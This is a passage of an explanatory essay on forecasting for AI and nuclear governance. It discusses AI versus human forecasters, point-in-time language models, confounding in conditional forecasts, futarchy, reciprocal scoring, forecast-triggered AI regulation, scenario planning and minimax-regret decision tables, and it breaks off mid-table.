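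There is also a reason to expect little connection between short-range and long-range accuracy. On short-range questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. People therefore do well on short-range questions mostly by expecting the world to carry on as before, whereas a global catastrophe, or a treaty that ends an arms race, is a break in the trend.

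The forecasters did worst when a trend sped up. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most.

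Experts sometimes predict change less accurately than superforecasters do. In the same tournament, climate experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did on both AI and carbon removal, but were more accurate only on AI. People who work on AI treaties may be similarly inclined to expect progress on treaties.

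The next batch of questions can be scored in 2030. The results will show whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over eight, but their accuracy over the remaining 70 years will still be untested.

### AI forecasters

Since 2024, researchers have also compared human forecasters with AI systems that search for news, reason about a question and give a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one such comparison, ForecastBench. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

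"Indistinguishable" means the data could not rule out equal accuracy. If the two were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed for Cassi's system would arise by chance 41% of the time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the comparison was unfair. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the result, but its points are reasonable. The human forecasts date from July 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate statistically to compare them with forecasts from systems answering newer questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The institute acknowledged that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

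Good Judgment's other complaint is that AI systems may be copying market prices. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the current prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Copying can't fully explain the systems' performance, because they also match superforecasters on questions that the institute generates automatically from sources such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict, and many of these questions have no market. But relying on market prices would be a serious weakness for long-range questions. For example, no deep market exists on whether an AI inspectorate will still be working in 2050.

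The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest that compares AI systems, or "bots", with a current human baseline. Its ten professional forecasters answer new questions each season. In the spring of 2026, they had three days for each question and could discuss it, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. To compare two teams, Metaculus takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome and multiplies it by 100. A score of −20 means, roughly, that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did.

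| Season | Score of the team of the ten best bots against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the latest gap is far too small to count as a human lead. The best individual forecasters are still human. Professionals took the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. According to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, AI systems in August held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best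 human forecasters.

AI has therefore caught up with top human forecasters as a group on ordinary short-range questions, and Alexander (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Asking an AI system is also far cheaper than hiring a team of superforecasters. A government interested in an inspectorate could ask for hundreds of forecasts about the next few months, such as whether a negotiating committee will meet by June or whether a particular company will accept a trial inspection, and update them daily.

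### From months to decades

AI systems have matched human forecasters over a few months, but this is very weak evidence about their accuracy over 25 years. Those forecasters' short-range skill had no visible link to their views of long-range risk. Developers can improve a system by testing it on thousands of recently resolved questions, but a 25-year question asked today won't have an answer until 2051.

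AI forecasters also seem to share at least one weakness with human forecasters. Alexander notes that the best of both have kept underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and by November it had done so. This error would carry over into any long-range forecast about an AI inspectorate, because such forecasts depend on how fast AI advances. Alexander also notes that nobody has yet shown that AI systems can forecast what a policy would change.

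Politics may be even harder to forecast. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The essay's technical claims mostly held up, including that chatbots would develop into agents, but its claims about politics and culture mostly did not. This is only one essay, but the difference makes sense. For years, anyone could forecast the growth of computing power fairly well by extending a line on a graph, whereas there is no similar trend to extend when forecasting what rival governments will agree to.

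### Could a model from the past supply a test?

Researchers could avoid waiting until 2051 by asking an AI system to forecast events that have already happened, but an ordinary language model has been trained on text about those events. The same problem arises when researchers use one to simulate the world wars. Economists call this *lookahead bias*, and it also affects work on much shorter horizons. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) presents tests to detect such problems when researchers evaluate a model's economic forecasts on data it was trained on.

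A cleaner solution is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes a series of such models, with a new version for each month from 2013 to 2024. These could help test forecasts over several years, but not over decades. For longer periods, researchers have built models from old books and newspapers. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one with a 1913 cutoff. In a test on 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025, the model predicted events after the cutoff less well than earlier ones, while a modern model showed no such change.

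A larger model, talkie, was trained only on text published before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that when asked about a second world war, talkie replied that none was coming, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but that a spark might set off a conflagration at any moment. Nobody can score that answer, for the same reason that nobody can score the weather forecast of 1964. To get answers they could score, researchers would have to ask for probabilities on precisely worded questions.

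Talkie's developers have so far mostly measured surprise, meaning how unlikely the model finds the words that describe an event. *Introducing talkie*, their announcement, reports that surprise rises after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. Surprise is different from forecasting accuracy, because a model from 1930 may find a sentence about a satellite unlikely due to its vocabulary, even if the model could have made a sensible guess about which countries would be rivals. The developers say they are still working on better tests of how forecasts worsen over time. *The Archive is Not a Toy*, a critique published by Active History, objects that other researchers can't reproduce the evidence for talkie's predictive ability.

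Another danger is that later information leaks into the training data. Old books often have later prefaces or are misdated in library catalogues, and despite the developers' filters, talkie picked up facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. Such leaks could invalidate tests of long-range political forecasting. For example, a model trained on text about the United Nations can't be fairly tested on whether the League of Nations will last.

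Even if developers solved these problems and built models with many different cutoff dates, they would have only one history to test them on. In that history, one world war determined the answers to hundreds of questions at once, just as it ended many international organisations. The period from 1800 to 2025 contains only nine separate spans of 25 years, or four of 50. Nine spans would still be a clear improvement on the study of nuclear powers and borders, which had two that overlapped by 16 years.

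## Can forecasts say which policy would work?

A government deciding whether to back a new institution needs to know how likely a catastrophe is and how far the institution would change that likelihood. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network, a group of nuclear risk analysts, put both questions to 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defines a catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years. The median expert gave this a 5% chance of happening by 2045, and the median superforecaster 1%.

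Participants then judged six policies. The table gives the median answers.

| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Limits on risky AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
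| All nuclear-armed states ratify the test ban | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| US president loses sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Ban on producing new material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | not reported | not reported |

If the six effects were independent, multiplying the experts' figures would give a cut of about 65%. They estimated 50%, so they seem to have expected the policies to overlap.

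The experts' estimates varied widely around the medians. For the network, the middle half ranged from a 10% cut to a 51% cut. Experts with more years in the field tended to expect less from policies. Few participants came from Russia, China or the Koreas, whose governments would have to use the network.

### What the participants had to imagine

The survey describes an encrypted network that keeps working when other systems fail and lets leaders talk directly, in pairs or in groups. It assumes that by January 2030 every nuclear-armed state has joined and is "actively participating". Some survey participants doubted that the network would help, because states have ignored hotlines before, but the assumption of active participation removes much of that problem. The experts' 25% therefore doesn't apply to a network that North Korea joined but never answered, which would be easier to set up.

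The description of failsafe reviews has the opposite problem. It requires each government to look for ways it might launch a weapon by accident or on a false alarm, plan how to reduce those risks, and produce a report, but it doesn't require the government to carry out the plan. The 20% therefore partly reflects each expert's guess about whether governments would do so.

For the adoption questions, Williams and colleagues moved every deadline back by three years. The 15% for the network is therefore the chance that it exists by January 2033.

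They also told participants to count only changes in risk that a policy would cause. In their example, news of an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia might lower a forecaster's estimate of the risk because the agreement limits weapons, or because it shows that relations have improved. Participants were to count only the first reason.

### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

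Without that instruction, a participant would have given an ordinary *conditional forecast*, the probability of one event given that another occurs. In this invented example, the network has no effect.

| Relations between the nuclear powers | Chance | Chance of adoption | Risk of catastrophe, with or without the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 25% | 2% |
| Bad | 50% | 5% | 8% |

States adopt the network 15% of the time overall, and in five cases out of six they do so when relations are good. The risk given adoption is therefore

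$$\frac{5}{6} \times 2\% + \frac{1}{6} \times 8\% = 3.0\%.$$

When states don't adopt the network, relations are good only 44% of the time, and the risk is about 5.4%. A forecaster who knew all this would correctly give a risk of 3.0% with adoption and 5.4% without it, so a useless network would seem to cut the risk by 44%. Statisticians call this *confounding*, which occurs when a third factor (here, relations) affects both adoption and risk.

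The example uses the experts' median estimates, an overall risk of 5% and an overall chance of adoption of 15%. Confounding alone could thus produce an apparent effect larger than the 25% they reported. The reliability of their figure depends on how well they could follow the instruction, which is hard to judge from outside. For instance, many participants who expected a large effect mentioned trust between states. Trust might grow because leaders use the network, but it might also be the reason they agreed to build it. Researchers could test the instruction's effect by giving it to a random half of the participants and comparing the two halves' answers.

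A conditional forecast estimates $P(C \mid A)$, the chance of catastrophe $C$ if we observe that the policy is adopted ($A$). A policymaker needs $P(C \mid do(A))$, the chance of catastrophe if someone brings about $A$ without changing the earlier causes of adoption.

Confounding can even reverse the apparent effect of a policy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

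### Three remedies and what they cost

Forecasters can estimate a policy's effect directly, as in the nuclear study. Karger and colleagues recommend asking what would happen if a government introduced the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged in the short run. Forecasters then have no reason to wonder what political events led to the policy.

Later events can't show who answered the direct question correctly, because only one of the two potential outcomes ever happens. The question also concerns a policy imposed regardless of circumstances. In the invented example, suppose that a working network would cut the risk by 10% when relations are good and by 30% when they are bad. If it were imposed on everyone, it would cut the overall risk by 26%. But states mostly adopt it when relations are good, and among those adopters it would cut the risk by only 19%. Even a perfect answer to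 the direct question would therefore overstate how much the networks that states actually build reduce the risk.

A second remedy is to ask separately about each background condition. In the example, forecasters would give 2% with and without the network when relations are good, and 8% with and without it when they are bad. The false effect disappears. *When are time series predictions causal?* (2026) proves a general version: under stated conditions, the effect of $a$ rather than $a'$ on a later outcome $Y$ is a difference between two predictions that share the same background information $X$,

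$$E[Y \mid X, A=a] - E[Y \mid X, A=a'].$$

It is hard to know which factors belong in $X$. Leaders' temperaments, military spending and a recent scare could all affect both adoption and risk. Five such factors, each with two values, make 32 combinations and require 64 forecasts, because each combination needs one forecast with adoption and one without. Forecasters must also use each factor's value from before the decision. If they hold relations fixed after adoption, their estimate leaves out any benefit the network has by improving relations.

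The cleanest remedy is to make the decision at random, as in a laboratory experiment, so that the two conditional forecasts differ only by the network's effect. No government will decide on a nuclear treaty at random, but a future inspectorate might randomize smaller choices, such as which sites get a new kind of inspection first, and forecasters could practise on those.

### Betting on decisions

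The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use betting markets to compare their options. His *Conditional Markets* uses the example of a government deciding whether to move troops. In one market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if war breaks out, and get their money back if the government doesn't move the troops. In a second market, they buy the same contracts but get their money back if the government does move the troops. A price of 3 cents in the first market and 5 cents in the second would suggest that moving the troops makes war less likely. Hanson later called government by such markets "futarchy".

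The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that these prices are conditional forecasts and have all the problems of such forecasts. Traders might expect a higher risk of nuclear war if an American president declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Part of the increase would come from the danger of the no-fly zone itself, but part would come from what traders inferred from the declaration about the president's mood and what else he might do.

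Dynomight argues that the problem would remain even if the government promised to do whatever the prices favoured, so that its mood had no influence, and illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. When trading closes, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin.

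Although coin A is the better choice, buyers do better by betting on coin B. If someone finds out that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and its buyers will get their money back. If someone finds out that it always lands heads, the buyers will collect $1. Buyers therefore pay more than 59 cents for a bet on B.

This problem may matter less if the secret comes out before the market closes. When Bolton Bailey ran the game with real traders, the price of B rose well above that of A, but it was right by the close because Bailey had revealed B's nature a day earlier. One reader of Dynomight's essay argued that traders have no reason to overpay if they expect the organiser to flip B without learning anything more.

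Dynomight then changed the game so that trading might end at any moment, with the end and the revelation equally likely to come first. The fair price $U$ of a B contract before either happens must satisfy

$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.59) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.59 + 0.41U),$$

where $0.41U$ is the refund if B turns out to be the tails coin. This gives 74 cents. By the same formula, B would outsell A even if its chance of heads were only 43%, so half the time the organiser would flip a much worse coin.

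In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both games distort prices but considers the problem avoidable. It arises only when new information appears after traders set a price and before someone makes the decision. Organisers can announce the time of a decision just before making it, and let people with inside knowledge trade. If the timing is uncertain, they can open a new market before each possible decision date, with "wait" as one of the options.

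Hanson's answer works well for a company board that can decide in a single meeting, but it is much less convincing for a treaty. Nine governments would have to agree to the crisis network and then take part in it, probably over several years, and new information would arrive throughout. The people with inside knowledge would include Russian and Chinese officials, who could also profit by changing their governments' decisions.

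Hanson also notes that random decisions remove the bias. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast doesn't reliably reward honest forecasting, but that adding some randomness can, even if the rule still heavily favours the best-looking option. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies this to choosing which scientific studies to repeat. If each study has a 5% chance of selection, the organiser multiplies the payoffs on the selected studies by 20 to make up for the 95% that pay nothing. For a government, this would mean accepting a 5% chance of taking the option that looked worse.

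A contract on nuclear catastrophe by 2045 ties up money for almost two decades, and a trader who correctly bets on war may not survive to collect the payout.

### Finding early indicators

If an outcome is too distant to bet on, researchers can look for nearer events that would change people's minds about it. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, did this for the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three skilled generalist forecasters, asking each for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would shift their estimate of the risk. Some events branched from others, forming a tree. The researchers turned the responses into 75 precise questions and ranked them by *value of information*, a measure of how much a forecaster expects to learn from a question's answer.

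The table illustrates this with the experts' medians from the nuclear study. It uses the simplest version of the measure, the average change in a forecast that starts at 5%. The risk if an event doesn't happen follows from the other figures, since the risks with and without the event, weighted by probability, must average 5%.

| Event by 2030, as judged in 2024 | Chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Average change |
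|---|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 10% | 3.3% | 2.5 points |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 1.25 points |
| Russia and NATO fight | 5% | 15% | 4.5% | 1.0 point |

Fighting between Russia and NATO would be the most alarming of the three, but it is the least useful to ask about because the answer will probably be no, and a no would hardly change the forecast.

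In the AI study, eight forecasters scored a selection of the new questions and ten popular ones from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. One of the best new questions was about AI systems taking away people's ordinary rights on a large scale, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

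The comparison somewhat favoured the new questions, since the websites had not chosen theirs to shed light on extinction. Even the best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response, scored only 6.3% of the maximum. The scores also measure how much eight people *expected* to change their minds, which nobody can check until the events happen or fail to happen. The method is expensive too, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking fewer questions per interview and getting some help from language models.

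An early indicator can be useful despite confounding, because it only has to predict what is coming. Confounding becomes a problem when someone uses the tree to choose a policy. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if AI took away rights in this way. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why, since such a shock might push governments to act and so make people safer. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each of these questions. In another of its studies, a similar group expected the risk to fall after a different kind of warning, in which AI killed many people or did great damage.

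### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasters also need a reason to think hard about questions whose answers won't be known in time to reward them for accuracy. Karger and colleagues' method, *reciprocal scoring*, divides skilled forecasters into two groups and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median. If a forecaster believes the other group is careful and well informed, the best way to predict its median is to estimate the true answer.

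Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring with 1,284 online participants, using ten short-range questions on topics such as the weather and oil prices. They scored one group against actual outcomes and another, the reciprocal scoring group, against a panel of superforecasters. They told a control group that accuracy would not count. The first two groups were almost equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person considered possible, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse.

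In the summer of 2020, researchers used the method on questions whose answers could not be checked. Two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 responses to COVID-19 would save that year. The teams could not communicate, but their rankings had a correlation of 0.83. They expected a package of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, preventing more than 40,000 deaths.

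Agreement of this kind is weak evidence of accuracy. The same forecasters expected 280,000 American deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were about 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for just the first nine months of 2021. Later research supported the forecasters' low ranking of bans on large gatherings, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that the stay-at-home order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

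The method's main weakness is that it rewards forecasters for making the same mistakes as their colleagues. A forecaster with information the others lack can score better by ignoring it. Everyone could also settle on an easy answer, such as the first number in a web search. To reduce these risks, Karger and colleagues suggest large teams, anonymity and forecasters who care about their reputations. Even so, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. This flaw is serious for forecasts about AI, because skilled forecasters have tended to collectively underestimate AI progress, and reciprocal scoring would have rewarded them for it.

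Williams and colleagues used reciprocal scores to look for the most trustworthy participants in the nuclear study. Experts who were good at predicting their colleagues' estimate of catastrophe tended to think the policies less likely to be adopted, while those who were good at predicting their colleagues' views on nearer events tended to think them more likely. Neither score was significantly linked to beliefs about how well the policies would work, so the scores can't help anyone choose between a 25% cut and a 15% cut.

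### Forecasts as a trigger for regulation

Some people want to build forecasts into the law. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that a public body or its contractor run several AI forecasters with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months if development continued as planned. If a forecast exceeded a set threshold, regulators would step in, most naturally by pausing development. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

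Many existing plans instead tie safeguards to abilities that a model has already shown. Abaluck argues that this may be too late, since a dangerous ability could appear before anyone tests for it. The forecasters would first have to show that they are accurate on more frequent events, such as the performance of unreleased models, and that they can beat people who lack inside information. Abaluck would also use prices from prediction markets, including markets inside the companies, where employees would have to trade with money they are given. These internal markets would include the insiders whom Hanson wants to take part.

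It is a sensible design for an alarm, but success at forecasting frequent events may not carry over to disasters. A decade without a disaster would also prove little, since even a risk of 3% a year leaves a 74% chance of getting through ten years without one. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) explains that people can check a conditional forecast only for the option they take. If regulators pause development because of a 10% forecast, nobody will learn whether 10% was right. Companies would say the forecast was too high, and they would have a strong motive to hide information from the forecasters beforehand. Abaluck proposes audits and heavy penalties for concealment, and leaves the choice of threshold to later work.

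Regulators could use the alarm to learn that some action is needed, but not to choose which one, because confounding would again be a problem. One of Abaluck's sample questions asks for the chance of a biological disaster that kills at least a million people if OpenAI releases a future model without enhanced safeguards. A company that skipped those safeguards would probably be careless in other ways too, so comparing this forecast with one for a release that had them would exaggerate their effect. Abaluck concedes that forecasts of what each regulation would change are more relevant to decisions, but expects them to depend heavily on the details of the rule.

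## What can be done when probabilities cannot be trusted?

Forecasters can estimate how much a crisis network would reduce the risk of nuclear war, but a government then has to decide whether to believe them, sometimes with little evidence. For example, superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of six, and their accuracy on short-range questions didn't show which group to trust.

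Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call this situation *deep uncertainty*. By their definition, uncertainty is deep when experts don't know, or decision-makers can't agree on, at least one of three things: how the system works, how probable its possible states are, or how to value the outcomes. Two governments discussing an AI inspectorate might disagree about whether inspections would slow dangerous research or drive it into hiding, how soon dangerous systems will arrive, and how much economic growth to give up for safety. More data might settle some of these disagreements, but not the one about how to weigh growth against safety.

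### A review of AGI forecasting

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy institute, review efforts to predict when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, a level often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Language models wrote most of the first drafts, which the researchers then checked and revised. They did not attempt a systematic review, because most of the literature is in blogs and forums.

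Nobody has a track record at predicting AGI, since it is a single event that had not happened when forecasters made their predictions. The tests that measure AI progress also soon stop distinguishing between the leading models. On one test of expert knowledge, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, after which the leading models all scored close together near the top of the scale. The most influential forecasting models each come from one person or team, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce their results. Forecasts can also affect what they predict, because an early predicted date attracts money and talent.

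Small changes in definition also matter a great deal. In one large survey, AI researchers' median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Employers need time to adopt new machines, but 69 years is so long that the wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap.

Sarma and colleagues make eight recommendations, three of them about using forecasts. Planners should use forecasts to construct scenarios instead of fitting a policy to one predicted date. They should prepare responses in advance and choose observable triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. They should also ask forecasters how the outlook would change under different policies. The other five recommendations are meant to improve the forecasts:

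- bring in researchers from more disciplines
- have independent teams test the influential models
- pay for continuing tests of AI abilities outside the companies
- monitor progress far more often than once a year
- have companies track how much of their own research AI is doing

Some of these depend on others. For example, a government can't act on the trigger about AI research unless companies measure that share in a standard way and report it.

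The advice to plan for serious scenarios without first agreeing on their odds comes from defence planning. Armed forces prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think one unlikely. The advice makes sense for preparations that take few resources, such as deciding who would take charge in a crisis. It is less convincing for a measure that would sacrifice years of economic growth, where a government needs at least a rough idea of the odds.

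### Scenario planning

In *scenario planning*, a group picks the most important uncertainties, combines them into a few contrasting stories about the future, and asks how a policy would fare in each. Supporters claim that this reveals assumptions people didn't know they were making and lets them work out responses before they need them. *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the British government's science office (GO-Science) published in June 2026, combines six uncertainties into five futures. It leaves out new British government policies so that officials can test their own in each future.

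The best-known success story is Shell's. In the early 1970s the oil company's planners, led by Pierre Wack, described a future in which oil-producing countries sharply raised prices. Supporters say this helped Shell respond to the 1973 oil shock. But this is one company, and people retell the story because it turned out well.

Experiments give some support for using scenarios. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, which usually helps because most people's ranges are too narrow. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that a full scenario exercise made students less sensitive to how a choice was worded and improved their decisions on the measure used. Neither experiment could show whether scenarios improve decisions whose results take decades to appear. Scenarios can also distort judgment. When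 Philip Tetlock asked experts to think through many possible futures for a country, the probabilities they gave often added up to well over 100%.

Adding detail to a scenario makes probability estimates less trustworthy. At a forecasting conference in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that there would be both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. But the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both do. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension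 easier to imagine.

A long story can sound convincing and still be very unlikely, because each added step lowers the chance that the whole story comes true. This applies to the four steps from adopting an inspectorate to lowering the risk.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a 90-page scenario about a hypothetical institution. The announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Each country regulates its own companies and lets the other verify that it is doing so. Leading developers publish their research, and companies in several countries catch up with them. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses development when AI systems roughly match the best human experts, while those systems work on making more capable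 ones safe.

According to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the group he leads, which wrote Plan A, puts the chance of the plan "or something like it" happening at 5–20%. Almost all of that probability is for "something like it", because the exact sequence of events in the plan's 90 pages has almost no chance of happening. Kokotajlo also puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments follow the plan.

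Writing out a plan in detail can be a good way to find its faults, even though the detail is a poor guide to whether the plan will happen. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals run into trouble as soon as someone tries to write a plausible story in which they work. Plan A, for instance, had to address what would happen to all the new chips if the deal collapsed, because countries could then race faster than before. The same danger appears in Gan's model of a pause. Plan A proposes that each side should be able to disable or destroy data centres built after the deal.

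Writing a scenario can reveal only the faults that the story allows, however. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains that the authors had the United States make only good choices while other countries pursued their own interests. The story can therefore help test whether China might agree to a deal or cheat on it, but not whether an American president would propose one or the next president would keep it. This is a large omission, since the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement while inspectors were reporting that Iran had complied.

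Some of the technical claims behind Plan A could be checked within a few years. The tests in the right-hand column are suggestions, not part of the plan.

| Claim | Possible early test |
|---|---|
| Equipment to verify what data centres are doing could be ready in one to two years | Install it in a working data centre and pay experts to fool it |
| Verification would add about 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre | Add up the costs of that trial |
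| Governments could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips | Ask auditors to find a sample of chips whose locations are already known to the organisers |
| With a tenth of the computing power, runaway AI progress would be about six times slower | Give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress |

The last test would be only partial, because no small team can reproduce an industry in which AI does most of the research. The paper's 80% range for the slowdown is 3.5 to 8 times.

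The story also includes political events that anyone can check later. SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* mentions an AI transparency law in 2027 and AI as a leading issue in the 2028 presidential election. If these happened, they would be modest evidence that the authors understand American politics, but not that the deal would work. The most important claims will take much longer to check, including the estimate that a secret project using hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead, and the hope that the deal would last that long. In a follow-up, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the group asks for more serious research on how often such agreements decline.

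### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues would not rely on one story, or even five. In *robust decision making*, a computer generates hundreds to millions of possible futures, and people use them to look for weaknesses in a policy. The steps are:

1. List the available actions, the uncertainties, the ways of judging success, and the possible relationships between them.
2. Run each policy through many futures.
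3. Search for the futures in which a promising policy does badly.
4. Revise the policy and test it again.

A policy is *robust* if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, judged by the different values of the people involved. It need not be the best in any single future.

Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century, using a simple simulation and four ways of judging success. No fixed policy was robust. They then tried setting environmental targets and adjusting policy each year to meet them, but the computer found futures in which that also did badly. They settled on a version with a "safety valve" that eased the effort when the targets became too expensive to meet. Colleagues then proposed surprises to test it further. The policy still failed in a few futures, and the researchers described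 what a government would be betting on if it chose the policy anyway.

They did not recommend the policy to any real government, because the simulation was too simple and RAND staff had stood in for the people the policy would affect. The demonstration still shows why robust policies are often adaptive, which is another reason to let an inspectorate update its technical thresholds.

### Working out regret

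To compare policies without probabilities, Lempert and colleagues use *regret*, the gap between how well a policy does in some future and how well the best available policy would have done there. For policy $j$ in future $f$,

$$\text{regret}(j,f) = \max_{k}\,\text{score}(k,f) - \text{score}(j,f),$$

where $k$ runs over all the available policies. The *minimax-regret* rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

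Suppose governments are considering three designs for AI governance. Under "reporting", companies must disclose incidents, but nobody can block a model. Under "licensing", inspectors can block any large model from the start. "Staged powers" begins with reporting and adds the power to block after an agreed warning sign.

AI progress might be slow, it might be fast but confined to a few huge data centres, or dangerous models might become cheap enough to train anywhere. In the third case, staged powers does worst because developers hide incidents to avoid triggering stricter rules. The scores are invented and out of 100, with regrets in brackets.

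| Design | Slow | Fast | Scattered | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 80 (0) | 20 (50) | 40 (0) | 50 |
| Licensing | 40 (40) | 70 (0) | 30 (10) | 40 |
| Staged powers | 60 (20) | 50 (20) | 20 (20) | 20 |

The rule chooses staged powers, although that design is not the best in any of the three futures.

We can also add a future in which governments argue endlessly about whether the warning sign has appeared. In that future, reporting scores 60, licensing 55 and staged powers 10. The largest regret for staged powers rises to 50, so licensing becomes the choice under the rule.

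We can instead keep the original three futures and add a fourth option, a fund for vaccines and computer security with no rules for developers. The fund scores 10 in the slow and fast futures but 85 in the scattered one, which raises every other design's regret in that future.

| | Reporting | Licensing | Staged powers | Defence fund | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 50 | 40 | 20 | – | Staged powers |
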